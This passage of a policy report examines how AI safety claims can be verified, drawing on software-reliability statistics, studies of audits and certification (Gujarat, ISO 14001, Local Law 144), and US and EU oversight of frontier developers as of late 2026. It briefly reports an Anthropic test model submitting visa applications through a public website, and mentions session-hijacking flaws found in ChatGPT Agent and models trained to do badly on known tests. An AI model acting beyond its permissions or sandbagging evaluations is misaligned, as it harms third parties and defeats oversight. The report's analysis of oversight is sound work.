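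Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. They also cite a calculation that helps justify the strict requirement. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

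The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters had concluded that no available method could produce a trustworthy figure. The guidance describes good practice and documentation instead, so a certifier relies largely on evidence about how engineers developed and checked the program.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a good development process insufficient evidence that software is reliable. Such a process may well produce reliable software, but a short record of success proves little. If a method has worked in all n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found their basic message still valid and complained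 that users of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, still couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability.

Engineers can make better use of mixed evidence by setting it out as a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that no payment above €1,000 goes out without proper approval. It would depend on three smaller claims:

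1. The payment software blocks larger payments until a manager approves them. The evidence is a proof and a set of tests.
2. Only managers can give approval. The evidence is a check of the access controls.
3. Managers read requests before approving them. The evidence is a series of staged requests that they ought to reject.

A critic can now see that the third claim is the weakest and ask how many staged requests the managers approved. But the format doesn't strengthen weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

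Safety arguments often go wrong when they treat safeguards as independent. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one disguised request in 1,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through for one disguised request in a million. If every disguise that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the rate is one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

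### How far the comparison with aviation carries over

Besides adopting safety arguments, AI developers can reduce how much they rely on the model. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. A bank could likewise assume that its AI agent will sometimes try to make a bad payment, and make sure that something else stops it. This works for payments because the bank controls the account, but not for dangerous advice, which a user can act on elsewhere.

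A certificate for a sound development process is probably weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a flight-control program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers gain confidence from simple designs and from small changes to products with a good record, and past success counts only if the new product closely resembles the old ones. Frontier models are large and trained on enormous amounts of data, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A developer can document every step of the training and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to an unusual request.

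AI has one advantage over aviation because experience accumulates very quickly. A model with ten million requests a day handles three million in about seven hours. A developer could therefore establish a tight upper bound on some failure rates soon after release, though any failures would reach real users. But somebody has to recognise the failures. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point in 2011, when cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible and the doubt had shifted to whether the software that ran and marked the tests was correct. If an automatic judge cannot recognise a certain kind of harm, checking another three million answers won't reveal it.

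The fourth premise is therefore true of the systems around a model and of frequent, well-defined failures. For rare failures and determined attackers, a standard can require serious testing and a written safety argument, but passing won't show that the danger is absent. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as a social and political decision. They also warn against schemes that reward compliance and give engineers little reason to check whether the recommended practices work.

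| Property | How testable | What a tester can do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder's output is correct | Very | Compare every sample with the reference | Combinations of tools outside the tests |
| The system logs every request | Very | Send marked requests and compare totals | Whether anyone reads the log |
| Only authorised people can use a function | Largely | Try to get in and inspect permissions | Stolen passwords and unknown flaws |
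| Staff report incidents on time | Largely | Stage incidents and check old complaints | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| The model gives a defined harmful answer less than 1% of the time | Fairly, if testers agree on scoring | Run several hundred independent prompts | Requests unlike those in the test |
| The model fails less than once in a million ordinary requests | Barely before release | Run three million clean trials, or estimate from fewer | Errors by the judge and changes in use |
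| The model resists determined attackers | Partly | Run several independent campaigns | Methods that nobody has tried |
| The model is safe in general | Not as a single property | Divide the claim into narrower ones | Whatever the narrower claims omit |

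## What studies of certification and audits have found

A good safety test achieves little if companies can claim to have passed it without anyone checking closely. Most research on how companies behave under weak checking comes from fields older than AI, including studies of chemical plants and textile factories by economists and political scientists. Other evidence comes from a breast implant fraud that reached the EU's highest court and from New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software.

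### A chemical industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

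No outsider had to verify these reports. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short. They compared members with other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted 130 where 100 was normal therefore counted as dirty, even if a larger plant emitted far more.

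Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known ones. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code did not help its members than that it made them worse.

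The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, a real improvement that the association could have cited. But the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

The study's emissions data don't show whether members became better at preventing accidents or supervising suppliers, which the code also covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included third-party verification.

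### Certified factories

ISO 14001, ISO's standard for environmental management, adds the outside auditors that Responsible Care lacked. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets the company set its own level of performance. Certification can initially cost a facility from $25,000 to over $100,000.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured legal compliance, not pollution. The average facility broke air-pollution rules in 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or 2.7 months out of 24. They estimated that certification reduced this by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from a week to almost three and a half months.

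Certified and uncertified facilities are difficult to compare because facilities choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose 100 well-run plants each break the rules for one month, 100 badly run plants each break them for five months, and certification changes nobody's behaviour. If only the well-run plants seek certificates, the certified plants will still average four fewer months of violations.

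| Which plants seek certificates | Average for certified plants | Average for the rest | Apparent effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 well-run and 20 badly run | 2.0 months | 3.7 months | 1.7 months better |
| 20 well-run and 60 badly run | 4.0 months | 2.3 months | 1.7 months worse |

Selection can create an apparent effect as large as the one Potoski and Prakash estimated, or hide a real one. In the second row, certified plants would still look worse than the others even if certification had prevented one month of violations at each of them.

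To deal with this, Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would seek a certificate, using their size, emissions, inspections and earlier compliance, then adjusted the comparison. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that emissions affect a facility's legal compliance only by influencing whether it certifies. They argue that this is reasonable because the law mostly prescribes equipment and reporting rather than amounts of pollution. A badly run plant might still both pollute more and neglect its paperwork, but Potoski and Prakash report that their result doesn't depend on this assumption.

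The evidence is mixed on whether certificates go to companies that were already better than the rest. In Potoski and Prakash's data, facilities with higher emissions were more likely to certify, and those with middling compliance records were more likely to do so than those with very good or very bad ones. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, suggest that heavy polluters may certify to calm the public and attract fewer inspections.

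Selection is less of a problem for a buyer than for a government. In the first row of the table, 75% of the certified plants are well run, compared with half of all plants, so a buyer can use the certificate to find a good supplier even though certification doesn't improve any plant. If a government made the same certificate compulsory, it would no longer help buyers identify well-run plants, and the plants would be run no better than before.

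### Certificates without the work behind them

Studies disagree on whether certification reduces pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash looked at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did. Nemati and colleagues list several studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) offered an explanation for why studies disagree. They found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified facilities, but certified facilities that carried out the standard thoroughly did better than uncertified ones, while those that carried it out poorly did not. If half of all certified facilities carry out the standard and cut their pollution by 20%, and the other half do nothing, the average cut is 10%, which a small study could easily miss.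 Studies with different mixtures of facilities would then reach different answers without any of them being wrong.

This result also has a selection problem. Managers who take a standard seriously may run cleaner plants anyway, so the thorough facilities might have done well without it. Even so, anyone who relies on the certificate alone can't tell the thorough plants from the others, because both hold the same one.

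Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance according to their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. This is roughly what the compliance condition for television makers predicts, with customers creating both the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 also depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

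### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

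The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), while plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

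Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. For two years, these plants had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
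3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

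| Share of readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The old system's figures for airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, while the re-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows the plant complying without being implausibly low.

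Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Duflo and colleagues could therefore attribute the improvement to the auditors' incentives rather than to better auditors joining the new scheme.

### Why the parts depend on one another

Suppose a false report earns an auditor 10 in future business from the plant it audits, but costs the auditor 30 if a re-check exposes it. With a 20% chance of a re-check, the expected loss is 6, so the auditor still profits from lying. Random assignment removes the gain of 10, and the same chance of a re-check is then more than enough to deter false reports. But random assignment and a guaranteed fee would not work without re-checks, because the auditor could make up the results and save the cost of laboratory tests.

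Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument for treating the reforms as a package, and the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The only clue is a jump in reported pollution at the plants with the new rules at the start of the second year, just as pay began to depend on accuracy. That comparison wasn't randomised, so something else might have changed at the same time.

More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above the limits.

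The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Plants reduced their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring the harshest response. If the regulator had ignored every report, honest auditing might have done very little to reduce pollution.

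The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system influence the average, and limiting their weight shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year under either system. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues say the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

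### A certifier that did not look

The Gujarat auditors often reported readings they probably knew were wrong. A certifier can also miss a fraud because nothing obliges it to check where the fraud is. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. EU law required a notified body to assess the company's quality system, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

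A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that its staff would have discovered the fraud if they had read the company's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the rules on when patients could claim damages to national law.

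Under that rule, a certifier that checked very little was less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to check further. PIP could prepare for each visit, and a well-kept quality manual did not show what went into the implants. In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. This is a clear improvement, but these audits are still far less frequent than the re-checks in Gujarat.

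### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to AI safety than the other cases because it requires audits of automated tools. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required audits and notices as job applicants would, five months after enforcement began. The students found audits posted by only 18 of 391 employers, and notices by only 13. The study can't show how many of the 95% without a posted audit were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers judge this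 for themselves, and two companies can use identical software when only one of them may need an audit.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have seen its audit results and kept them private.

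The published results are also hard to interpret. Auditors compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that American employers commonly use as a warning sign. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with lower ratios may have chosen not to publish. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, according to *Null Compliance*, while an audit that reveals bias could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim.

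Local Law 144 doesn't require any minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 can remain in use under this law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, so these decisions are left to the auditor. Most employers rent their software from another company, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine its inner workings or training data.

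Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. RiskTemplate sells compliance help, and these were potential violations, not confirmed ones, but the size of the gap suggests that the agency's checks missed a good deal. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

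### What separates the schemes that worked

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the checker | What a bad result could lead to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nobody, as companies assessed themselves | Gentle pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than others |
| ISO 14001 in the United States | The facility | Loss of the certificate, with regulators inspecting separately | Better legal compliance in one study, mixed results on pollution |
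| Gujarat's old audits | The plant | Little, because the regulator distrusted the reports | Many false reports |
| Gujarat's new audits | Researchers chose, a central pool paid | Severe penalties for the dirtiest plants | Far fewer false reports, and less pollution |
| PIP's certification | The manufacturer | Loss of approval to sell | The certifier missed the fraud |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | No penalty for bias under this law | Few published audits |

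Requiring an outside auditor is clearly not enough, since Gujarat's plants, PIP and New York's employers all had to use one. Gujarat's new system differed in that the auditor's income did not depend on pleasing the plant, someone else repeated part of the work without warning, and a regulator was prepared to act on the worst results. King similarly writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use outside coercion and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

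ISO 14001 is the main counterexample, since facilities chose and paid their own auditors and still seem to have obeyed the law more. But clean-air regulators also inspected these facilities and could punish violations. The certificate may have helped managers meet obligations that regulators were already enforcing, rather than replacing the need for enforcement.

### From factories to frontier models

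The failures probably apply to AI more readily than the successes. Gujarat's auditors misreported quantities that any competent laboratory could remeasure a few days later. An auditor who depends on a frontier developer for income can be lenient more easily, because many of the questions require judgment, such as whether the developer chose a sensible limit for a dangerous ability.

Re-checks should work well for AI where a test has an agreed method of scoring. They might be easier than in a factory, where emissions change from day to day, because a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model and let a second laboratory run the same prompts. But if the laboratories disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, different results don't show that either was dishonest.

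Randomly assigning auditors is harder when there are only a few developers. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to choose from, and any of them could learn fairly quickly to sample wastewater at a new plant, whereas an auditor may need months to understand a frontier developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. They add that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reputation to lose, but that American experience shows reputation doesn't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. Paying auditors from a central pool doesn't require many developers, so that part of the reform should be easier to copy.

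American nuclear power may be a closer parallel to AI than textiles are, because it also involves few companies and the possibility of a rare disaster. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's own safety institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice disclosed its assessment of an operator to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Regulation also protected nuclear operators from some of the competition that AI developers face, so an AI developer that slows down for safety has more to lose to its rivals than a nuclear operator did.

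New York's experience is most relevant to what an audit covers. A frontier developer that decides which models and departments a standard covers has the same kind of discretion as an employer that decides whether its hiring tool is covered. Unless someone else can check that decision, the lack of a published audit may be no evidence of whether a dangerous model exists.

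## Who checks AI developers' compliance now

In the United States, frontier developers still write most of the safety rules that apply to them, and they can usually decide whether outsiders may examine their models. The European Union can demand documents and inspect a model against the developer's wishes, but it has had those powers only since August 2026. These are the main arrangements as of December 2026:

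| Arrangement | Yardstick | Checker | Access | What the developer must publish | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Controls that each company designs | An auditor the company hires | Whatever the company grants | A roadmap for its controls | None stated |
| US tests before release (voluntary) | Undisclosed tests of hacking ability | Federal agencies | Early access, if the developer offers it | Nothing known | None |
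| California's SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework | The state's attorney general | Incident reports and risk summaries | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | Incident reports | The framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
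| EU AI Act | The act's duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents and the model itself | A summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer protection law | The company's own public claims | The Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony it can demand | Nothing | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

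### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

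1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and afterwards. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
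4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first two layers are first-party assessment. The third is third-party assessment only if the auditor doesn't work under the company's control.

The accord gave no dates. The White House added some on December 3, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

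| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

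The order of these dates is slightly odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. The board committee may then meet with no audit to read, since the auditor has no deadline. A company that signed an audit contract on December 31 and received the report in 2029 would have met every deadline on the list.

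The wording of the auditor's role has also shifted. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. In the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds like a bigger job, which few auditors could honestly claim to have completed.

### The dispute over who may audit

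Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Another auditor might agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole system. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

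She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and an independent review of the auditors' work. The gap she describes is real, although her firm would benefit from such rules, because it sells accredited AI assessments and a competitor without accreditation might have to leave the market. The firm also certified Anthropic, one of the signatories.

Auditor qualifications would close only part of that gap, because a qualified auditor can depend on a developer's fees as much as an unqualified one.

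On the day of the signing, the vice president said that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He said that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse the models.

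The signatories made a more modest case. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text mentions possible future laws or regulations, so signing it doesn't rule them out. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

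Speed is probably the best argument for the accord, because six companies can change a voluntary pledge quickly. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act took more than three years, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete.

Trump's argument about complexity is weaker, because the accord relies on outside auditors. The third layer is worthless unless outsiders can understand the models, and if they can, complexity is no reason to let the companies decide what the auditors see. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet and society, rejects the whole approach and believes that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm.

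The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could lead to an industry standards body. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, such a body could get a common code adopted quickly but, as in that programme, members would be tempted to let each company report on its own compliance.

### Incident reports and government tests

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, has already made one demand that goes beyond the accord. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public website. The department had processed none of them. The task force responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents at once and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic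 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement included no means of enforcement or penalty.

The episode also shows the limits of relying on developers to report incidents. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the department learned about the August applications more than a month after the model submitted them. If a developer doesn't notice an incident, the government may have no other way to learn of it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system to give the government earlier warnings.

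The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including "model control and accountability". It adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the period ends around February 12, 2027. The companies' deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal standards will have passed by then.

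Developers can also let the government test a model before release. An executive order created a voluntary 30-day review for models with strong hacking abilities, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it gives the government no power to block a release. On August 3, the White House finalised a framework for the tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the framework is meant to test how well models can hack. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the text, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

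Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something too. But that doesn't explain why the government can't publish the subjects it tests, the results it considers worrying or the names of the models it has examined. Anyone can find out what HEVC's tests require of a decoder, but a customer who hears that a model has been through the federal tests can't tell what that means.

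The US body with the most experience of such tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test their models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a web browser. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing can work well when a developer wants to know about a fault and can repair it cheaply, but it has not yet been shown to work when the result would make the developer give up a profitable release.

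The centre's independence is now in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same centre under a new name, have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the accord and has presented it as a success, so a bad result for a signatory would also embarrass the people receiving the report.

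Developers can stop cooperating altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute, another government body, has tested models from several leading companies. In September 2026 it reportedly learned that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute depends on the developers' consent, so it could do little in response.

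### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer:

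- incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces such risks and reviews its decisions before release
- uses third parties to assess the risks and its safeguards
- protects unreleased models from theft

SB 53 doesn't name a standard or require a developer to adopt one. But a company that writes in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 must do so, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law can therefore make a voluntary standard binding, but only on companies that choose to commit to it.

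This arrangement rewards vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for hacking skills before release, while a second writes that it may use outside testers where appropriate. If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has broken its framework, because the second never promised one. Lawyers will probably advise developers to write like the second. Publishing the frameworks discourages this somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one is so vague.

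SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They would probably not have to report false visa applications that hurt nobody. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

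The law does not require an independent audit. A developer must explain how it uses third parties, but one that hardly uses them could comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's law after negotiations with the legislature, and like that law it doesn't require independent audits. It gives developers less time than California does to report safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could become more important than the fines, because its staff's main job will be to read the frameworks and notice what is missing, and California has no comparable staff. Other states, including Illinois, have also legislated on frontier models, so a developer may soon have to answer to several states.

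### The European AI Office

The AI Office can do three things that no voluntary arrangement allows. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer can be fined just for refusing access.

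These powers enforce general duties. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers that signed the Code of Practice can cite it as evidence that they comply. Most of the safety documents go to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders have to rely on the office to review them. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

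The maximum fine for a large AI developer is much higher in the EU than in California. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million, and the only drawback to the developer of skipping it is a possible fine. In the compliance condition c < b + pF, c is then $5 million and b is 0. California's maximum fine for a single violation, F, is $1 million, so the test would not be worthwhile even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of that fine exceeds 5/1,200, or about 0.4%.

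Authorities seldom impose the maximum penalty, and a Californian case could involve several violations and a lot of bad publicity. Still, a developer that thinks only about money has much more to fear from EU enforcement than from California's, provided that the AI Office uses its powers.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an American law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which it can apply to AI developers without an AI-specific statute. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent laboratory has tested its model, the FTC can act on that claim.

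The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted on a small scale against companies over their claims about AI products. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53%, not much better than chance. The case was simple because Workado had given a number that somebody could check. A claim that a model is "safe and trustworthy" would be much harder to disprove.

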